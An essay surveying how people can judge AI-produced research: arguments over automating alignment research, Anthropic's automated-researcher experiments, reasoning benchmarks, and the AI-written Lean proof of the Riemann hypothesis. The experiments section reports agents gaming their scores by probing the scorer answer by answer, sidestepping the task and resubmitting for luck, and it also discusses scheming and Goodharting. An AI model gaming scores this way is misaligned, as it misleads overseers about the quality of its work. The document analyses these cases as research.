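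Claims about long-term toxicity can take even longer to test. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol (DES) to prevent miscarriages. A trial published in 1953 found that it didn't prevent them, but Arthur Herbst and colleagues didn't link DES to a rare cancer in young women whose mothers had taken it until 1971. The cancer affected roughly one exposed daughter in 1,000. Researchers would have had to follow about 3,000 daughters for some 20 years to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Animal tests are faster, but someone then has to judge how far the animals resemble people.

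A conceptual argument may never be tested. If an AI system writes an essay arguing that governments should weigh harm to people 500 years from now as heavily as harm today, readers can look for contradictions and false premises, but no experiment or formal proof will show whether the conclusion is right. A reader who finds the essay convincing also can't easily tell whether they were persuaded by the argument or by the writing.

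A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case for a new AI model can have all four problems. People disagree about what "safe enough" means, and developers can't test a model by releasing it where it could do serious harm, so they have to rely on indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases part of its argument about sabotage on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and an assessment of the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview, also discusses "Goodharting", in which a model does well on a measure without having the property the measure was meant to track.

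In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) hopes that formal proof can let people check only the statement being proved, and thinks most of what people care about, even love, could be expressed mathematically. Miranda may be right, but nobody has yet written a formal statement of "this model is safe to release" that others would accept.

### The argument against handing over safety research

AI companies increasingly use AI agents for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what their developers intend. One plan is for each generation of agents to help assess the next, with people handing over more of the work each time. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that this could go badly wrong even if the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything.

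1. The result that matters most is an estimate of how likely the next system is to be scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden aim. The estimate has to be accurate as well as low.
2. Nobody can measure this directly without risking the harm they want to prevent. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how much these show.
3. People make systematic mistakes in such judgements. If developers train AI researchers on human approval, they reward work that sounds right to people, whether or not it is.
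4. The AI researchers may share flaws with each other and with the system they are studying, because they have similar training and data.
5. In most of science, people correct mistakes by trying again. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. In alignment, the first sign of a mistake might be a dangerous system already in use.
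6. AI researchers would therefore have to judge well the first time, and nobody knows a reliable way to train them to.

A calculation illustrates the third premise. Suppose an AI researcher's papers contain 90 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Reviewers catch 82 in all. If training then eliminates exactly those errors, 18 remain, nine of each kind, and reviewers would catch half of them. After a second round, about nine remain, nearly all subtle, and reviewers would catch fewer than two. The papers have improved a great deal, but anyone who judged them by what reviewers found would think they had almost no errors left. The problem would be worse if training also turned obvious errors into subtle ones.

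The fourth premise matters most when someone combines many results. Suppose ten papers each support the conclusion that a new system is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory has a 5% chance of being false, there is at least a 5% chance that all ten fail together. The combined assessment could therefore be badly overconfident even if the calculations in every paper are correct.

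Human research has these problems too, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge. They expect AI errors to be harder to spot, partly because agents make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model being tested. They also expect reviewers to hurry when there is more to read. These reasons are plausible, but nobody has measured whether AI-written safety research contains more undetected errors than human research of the same kind.

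### What the replies establish

Carlsmith thinks people have a real chance of automating this research safely, because much of it consists of ordinary experiments. In 2025, for example, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models they had trained to write insecure code also became misaligned in other ways. Another laboratory can repeat that experiment much faster than most experiments in biology. People have a good record of judging such work. Carlsmith worries more about what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue about the question.

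This reply is strong for individual experiments but weaker for the final assessment. Carlsmith himself says a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence. He is cautiously optimistic that people can do enough of this conceptual work themselves until AI systems match the best human researchers. Bowkis and colleagues are less optimistic, because even routine experiments involve choices, such as which behaviours to look for, that affect what the results mean.

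Another reply is that people can test AI judgement on questions with known answers. Carlsmith suggests withholding recent results in string theory from a model's training, then seeing whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure whether AI help, such as a debate between two systems, lets people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar tests, but object that success is useful only if it carries over to questions without known answers, and that nobody can check this directly. Researchers can test whether skill on easy problems carries over to harder ones they can still mark, but they always have to extrapolate from those to the problems they can't mark.

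Reliance can also grow in steps. Carlsmith would automate experiments first, then use the automated experimenters to improve ways of judging conceptual work, with people still able to intervene. This limits how much depends on an untested ability, but a long series of handovers is still risky. If each assessment has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that ten in a row are all right is only about 60%. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that a handover might also seem to go well at first and make people complacent.

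The best reason to try automating safety research despite this problem is that it will probably fall behind if AI systems speed up the development of more powerful AI while safety work depends on a few thousand human hours a week. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* argues for starting soon for this reason, but says that simply asking an AI system to "do alignment research" is a bad plan. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds that companies have strong commercial reasons to solve the problem of judging difficult AI work, since they face it in other fields. One reader replied that capabilities researchers can fall back on measures such as revenue and can recover from failure, while alignment researchers may not be able to do either.

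### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents did alignment research whose results were scored numerically. The task was weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, tested two small open models on predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. The score, called performance gap recovered, is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on the correct answers. For example, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on the correct answers. If the strong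 model reaches 75%, it has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, for a score of 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 agent-hours) and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents had far more working time, so the result doesn't show that they were better researchers hour for hour. They could also submit unlimited answers for scoring, which gave them many chances to score well by luck.

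The agents found several shortcuts that none of the researchers had predicted:

- On maths problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher.
- On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, though the task was to learn from the teacher's judgements.
- They also grouped coding solutions by which model had probably written them, because some models were right more often.
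- Some agents changed one answer at a time and watched the score to find out which answer was correct.

Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. But Wen and colleagues report that on maths and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on a separate set of test questions, so an ordinary test on new questions would not have exposed them. They recommend testing the agents' ideas on entirely different datasets.

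Anthropic's own tests, reported in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), had mixed results. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, the latter about twice the human baseline. The second-best scored 0.75 on maths but made the model worse at coding. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, produced no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic's summary says this trial used the most effective method, but the technical post identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested at that scale.

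Anthropic called the problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and said the results did not make its models general-purpose alignment scientists. The company expects the bottleneck to move from generating ideas to evaluating them.

An August follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), used more of the safeguards that the first experiment lacked. It gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each problem, the agents tried to improve a model's score on three to five benchmarks at once. They never saw the test questions, and another benchmark was hidden from them entirely. On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.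 Methods that the agents developed against only one benchmark did not carry over.

The agents' best methods also beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers on the seven problems where people had proposed any. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing it tried, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues say that this is not a direct comparison.

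The first version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The new title is more accurate, because the best methods closed 96% of the gap to a perfect score for reward hacking but only 26% for sycophancy. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. That is encouragingly few, but Claude Opus 4.8 both ran the agents and confirmed the cheating, so it may have missed some of the same things the agents would.

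In another test, an agent running the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The agent had been trying to improve its results on that same audit, so the comparison probably overstates how well the agent did.

Both experiments support Carlsmith's view that AI systems can do alignment research when people can measure the result. They mostly do not test the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, because in each case people had already decided what to measure. Chen and colleagues point out that new or rare failures have no benchmark, and that some may appear only in agents that work for days, where each test would be slow and expensive.

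### Judging work that has no score

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines three tests to try to measure how well AI systems judge work that nobody can mark against a correct answer. The main test has a model rate 1,461 arguments against various positions in philosophy, decision theory and AI risk, and compares its ratings with experts' ratings. The second checks whether a model's judgements are consistent. For example, a model shouldn't give a higher probability to "A and B" than to A alone. The third uses multiple-choice questions about decision theory that do have correct answers.

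The best model in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues estimate that the highest achievable score is about 91, because the experts' ratings vary. Scores had risen steadily since late 2024, and *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) concludes that the top models are beginning to approach expert performance at rating arguments. But one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated nearly all the arguments, so a model could score well partly by matching one person's views. Where several experts rated the same arguments, they agreed with each other more than models agreed with them, which suggests the ratings reflect more than personal taste.

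Models have done much worse at choosing which research to pursue. In *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, ten safety researchers scored 135 AI-written research proposals. When two researchers separately compared the same pair of proposals, they preferred the same one only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs. When a researcher was strongly confident in a judgement after discussion, researchers from outside that discussion agreed with it 68% of the time.

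Baig and colleagues built their benchmark from 92 comparisons in which one researcher was strongly confident and had given the two proposals clearly different scores. They estimate that experts would match that researcher's choice 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time, and the other models' scores were within the margin of error of chance. These were the clearest cases, so the 77% overstates how often experts agree about ordinary proposals. The benchmark measures only whether a model shares researchers' preferences, because nobody carried out the projects to see which were worth doing.

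Recordings of the discussions show why the experts disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which more careful reading can fix. In 23%, they had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, and running the project might settle some of these disagreements. In another 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success. More reading or experiments might not resolve those disagreements, and a model trained on the experts' choices would have to learn from one side or the other.

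## Whether a result can be known without being understood

People can have excellent evidence that a result is right without knowing why. A proof or study can give readers assurance that a claim is true, a reason why it is true, and the ability to use and extend it.

The first n odd numbers always add up to n², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. A proof assistant can give assurance that this holds for every n, and a picture can show why. Adding an L-shaped border of 3 dots to a single dot makes a 2 × 2 square, adding a border of 5 makes a 3 × 3 square, and so on. Each border needs two more dots than the one before. Someone who understands the picture can extend it to cubes. The layers that enlarge a one-dot cube to 2, 3 and then 4 dots along each edge contain 7, 19 and 37 dots, so 1 + 7 + 19 + 37 = 64 = 4³.

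Once people had checked Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they could be confident that the theorem was true and could use it. Gary Miller and Eric Bach had shown that if a generalised version of the hypothesis is true, a computer can settle whether a 600-digit number is prime by running a quick test at most about 3.8 million times. Alpöge proved that version too, so anyone can now rely on the method without following his argument. But at first nobody could learn from the code why the hypothesis is true, or find a technique in it to apply elsewhere. If an AI-written manuscript has no formal proof, people can't be confident in its result, use it or understand it until somebody reads the manuscript, even if the argument is correct and illuminating.

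### Proofs that nobody can survey

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their computer spent about 1,200 hours checking nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. The proof led philosophers to begin debating unread proofs, and in 1979 Thomas Tymoczko argued that it changed the kind of knowledge mathematicians had.

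1. A person can survey a traditional proof, meaning go through all of it and confirm each step.
2. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of this proof, and nobody could.
3. Mathematicians therefore accepted that part because they believed that the computer and its program had worked properly.
4. This is a belief about a physical machine, and the evidence for it comes from experience.
5. The theorem therefore rests partly on an experiment, as results in physics do.

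Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who admire a genius called Simon so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Relying on a computer looks much the same, but for Tymoczko the difference is that people have evidence that computers are reliable.

Paul Teller replied that surveying is how people find out that something is a proof, not what makes it one. That seems right, but Tymoczko could still be right about how people know the theorem. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists the four-colour theorem among those that people have since formalised. By Tymoczko's argument, the formal proof is still an experiment, though a much better one, because the kernel that checks it also runs on a physical machine.

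Tyler Burge (1998) disputed the step from relying on a machine to relying on an experiment. Someone who reaches the end of a 50-page proof no longer has most of page 1 in mind, and so relies on memory. But facts about memory are not premises of the proof, since memory only preserves what the reader has already worked out. Burge thought that testimony can preserve a justification in a similar way, because people are entitled to accept what they are told if they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. If a computer can preserve a justification too, people can know a theorem through it without using the machine's reliability as evidence.

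The condition about doubt is hard for AI-written proofs to meet, because AI systems sometimes pass a check without doing the task, and in July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof. Anyone who knows this needs evidence that the checks worked, such as the agreement of several kernels. That evidence comes from experience, so Tymoczko's description fits the Riemann proof better than Burge's does. This doesn't make the proof less certain than a traditional one, since human readers also make mistakes and people's confidence in referees comes from experience too.

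### Trusting other people's unseen work

John Hardwig argued in 1985 that scientists already depend on evidence they have never seen. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the experiment alone. If knowing a result requires having all the evidence for it, then none of the authors knew what they had found. Hardwig thought it more reasonable to say that people can know a result through others who have the evidence, or that the group knows it. He later added that trusting others in this way depends on their honesty and competence.

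In Hardwig's example of the physics experiment, somebody understood each part of the evidence, but the original Riemann proof's 17 million lines of Lean probably included many steps that no person had ever considered. Readers trusted people to run the checks honestly, but those people didn't understand the steps either.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this removes what is special about proof, which is that it gives mathematicians reasons that don't depend on anyone's word. Mathematicians trust each other in practice, but in principle each of them can check a proof alone.

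In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that the proof checker Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority". René Descartes wanted to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it, and by that standard Friedman does not know that such results are true before studying them. Friedman also values doubt for what it teaches. If you try to picture a straight line crossing a circle at three points, you fail, and the failure helps you see why two is the most possible. Lean's kernel, the part that checks proofs, can reject bad steps in place of a human sceptic, but people don't gain this kind of understanding from its verdict.

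Friedman's standard is too strict as an account of what mathematicians know. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to well over 10,000 journal pages, and nearly everyone who uses the classification trusts that other people have read them. Lean is also an unusual authority, because anyone with a big enough computer can repeat the check. But repeating it only gives better evidence that the theorem is true, so Friedman and De Toffoli and Duede are right that something is missing.

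### Reliable processes that nobody can follow

Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person if that person does not know everything about it that affects whether its result is justified. The process is essentially opaque if the person could never know all of this. A weather simulation with trillions of steps is opaque in this sense. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) points out that people already accept opaque programs. Nobody can look at the numbers inside a chess-playing neural network and explain how it chooses its moves, yet it beats grandmasters.

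Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) defended belief in opaque results with a view they called computational reliabilism.

1. A belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one whose results are usually true.
2. A process can be reliable even if nobody can follow it.
3. People can gather evidence of its reliability by verifying and validating it, by seeing whether its results survive changes in the set-up, from its past successes and failures, and from expert judgement.
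4. People can therefore be justified in believing an opaque result.

This view fits the Riemann proof well if the relevant process is the checking. People know a lot about how kernels work and how they have failed, and several kernels accepted the proof. On this view, someone who accepts the hypothesis because of those checks knows that it is true, even without knowing why.

Relying on a result without understanding it works much less well when an AI system is the only source, as with an unread manuscript that has no formal proof. There is no exact specification to validate the system against, other models may share its errors, its record may come from different problems or an earlier version, and few experts may have read its output. It is also unclear which record counts, because the model's error rate across all its manuscripts may be quite different from its rate in number theory, and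 philosophers have not agreed on how broadly to define a process when judging its reliability.

Suppose that 99% of one model's manuscripts are correct but only 60% of another's are, and nobody has measured either rate. By the first premise, a reader who believes a manuscript from the first model is justified, while a reader who believes one from the second probably isn't, even though both have the same evidence. For anyone deciding whether to build on a manuscript, the third premise matters more than the first, and the evidence it requires is often missing for new AI systems.

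### Proof as a social process

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that published proofs are informal and often wrong, so a proof alone can't explain why people believe a theorem. Confidence grows as mathematicians read the proof, simplify it, teach it and use the theorem in their own work, where a mistake would probably cause trouble. Nobody does this with formal proofs about programs because they are long and dull, so the three concluded that such proofs could not earn the same confidence.

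*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) concludes that they were right that acceptance is social but wrong about what people would end up scrutinising. By 2026 mathematicians mostly trusted the kernel's proof checking and asked whether the formal statement was right. This conclusion seems fair, since people do criticise, rewrite and reuse kernels and shared definitions, and their work supports every proof that depends on them.

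In 1988 James Fetzer rejected the social argument against proving programs correct, because a community's acceptance can't make a proof valid. He objected instead that a proof is about an abstract program, while a running program is a series of physical events. No theorem can guarantee that a processor won't overheat. This seriously limits claims about software in aircraft or hospitals. It matters less for a proof checker, because people can run the same file on many machines, and random faults are unlikely to make them all wrongly accept it.

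DeMillo and Lipton returned to the subject in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), after OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts. They make three objections, which they call specification, regress and utility.

**Specification** is the problem of who checks the definitions. According to Leonhard Euler's formula, a solid's vertices minus its edges plus its faces equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a hollow inside gives 4. Mathematicians needed about a century to work out which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton are right that an AI system could also choose a bad definition, though the Riemann proof used a statement that experts had already vetted.

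**Regress** is the problem of who checks the checker. DeMillo and Lipton cite the bugs found in Lean in 2026 and warn that one undetected flaw in a shared library could let people prove anything. The danger is real, but they are wrong that readers must also trust the language model's reasoning, since a sound checker makes that unnecessary. Claude's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, announced in September, had already contradicted their prediction that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems.

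DeMillo and Lipton's strongest objection is about utility. They argue that even a perfect certificate is nearly worthless if nobody can read the proof, because people value proofs for ideas they can use elsewhere. The test for primes shows that knowing a theorem is true can be useful by itself. DeMillo and Lipton would probably answer that mathematicians were already working out the consequences of the Riemann hypothesis without a proof. Either way, improving Lean's kernel would not give people the ideas they are missing.

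De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, take a more moderate view. They accept that a Lean proof makes a result certain and call it a genuine contribution, but they distinguish an answer from a solution, which also needs an argument that people can understand. The two used to come together because nobody could write a very complicated proof without grasping its main ideas. De Toffoli and Duede also warn that an insightful argument can still fail to show that its conclusion is true.

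The quotation marks around "proof" in the title of their later essay go too far. Many philosophers hold that an ordinary proof is a sketch of a formal one, which *Epistemic Value of Proof* (Weatherall and Wolfson, 2024) calls the Standard View. On that view, the formal proof Alpöge released is the full proof, and only the sketch is missing.

### Explaining the Riemann proof

When the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, they looked forward to work that would explain its new ideas. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that only one of the proof's more than 175,000 files contained comments. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the written version at 60,000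 pages, not the more than 250,000 that Alpöge had given and later called a joke. At ten pages every working day, 60,000 pages would take about 24 years to read.

Explanations of the proof soon followed. On 25 November, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a rewritten Lean proof in two versions, one of about 76,000 lines and one of about 300,000 lines that includes documentation for human readers. Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that six kernels accepted the shorter version and that it proves exactly the same five theorems as the original.

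*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) gives an outline that non-specialists can partly follow. The proof shows that a certain sum over prime numbers stays below a limit throughout some very long stretches of numbers. If the zeta function had a zero to the right of the line where the hypothesis places them, the sum would have to exceed that limit. A known symmetry then rules out zeros to the left. This outline begins to explain why the hypothesis would be true, but most of the difficulty is in explaining why the sum stays below the limit.

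Mathematicians have also written longer accounts:

- Rubinstein used three AI systems to help write a 265-page guide. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright.
- Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, follows Sernau's arrangement in more than 550 pages and presents the argument as complete without any reference to the Lean code.
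- Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation that leaves one essential bound unproved.

The Lean checks do not cover these written arguments, so other mathematicians still have to read them. But it took less than two weeks to get from code that nobody had read to a full written account, which counts against calling the proof a dead end. The Lean checks probably helped, because people are more willing to spend time explaining a proof when they know it is right.

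DeMillo and Lipton had challenged AI developers to send someone who could explain a result to a room of mathematicians and answer their questions. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. The social process that DeMillo and Lipton describe had clearly begun, although this wasn't quite the test they proposed, because Thorne wasn't one of the proof's authors.

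Explaining other people's proofs has traditionally earned less credit than finding new ones. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) proposes giving new and compelling explanations the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have received. McBurnett quotes the mathematician Terence Tao making a similar case for "proof digestion", which includes refereeing, explaining a result and finding the right proof instead of the first one.

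### The costs of not understanding

Errors in a result are harder to find and fix when people don't understand it. Euler's formula, for example, says that the number of a solid's corners, minus its edges, plus its faces, equals 2. A well-known proof removes one face and stretches the rest out flat. A solid shaped like a picture frame can't be flattened this way, so a reader who knows the proof can see which step fails. Mathematicians used this knowledge to find a more general formula, which gives 2 for solids without holes and 0 for solids with one hole through them. Someone who knew only that the original formula had passed a check would have learned from the frame that something was wrong, but not which step of the reasoning had failed.

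On the day Alpöge released his code, Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written draft proof of the same hypothesis appeared. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Readers can discuss and perhaps repair such problems because they can follow the draft's argument.

Work that nobody understands is also hard to change. Jay reports that volunteers tried to shrink the original Riemann proof by deleting code that the final theorems didn't use. They could remove only about 8%, and the reduced version never compiled. Sernau's team shortened the proof far more by reworking it.

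People also can't reuse a method they don't understand. Alpöge expects his method to prove an even more general form of the hypothesis. An AI system might do this before anyone understands the method, so a lack of human understanding need not stop progress. But people would then depend on the system to tell them which other problems the method suits. They would also miss what they could learn from failed attempts. Lance Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that some of his theorems came from a failed attempt to prove something else.

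Not understanding why a result holds is probably most harmful when the result is a claim about the world. A theorem states its conditions, so people can tell where it applies without understanding its proof. Empirical results don't come with a complete list of the conditions under which they hold. Suppose an AI system predicts from scans which patients will respond to a drug, and it has been right 95% of the time at one hospital. If nobody knows why it works, its users can't tell whether it detects something about the disease or something about that hospital's scanner, so they won't know whether to trust it at another hospital until they have tested it there.
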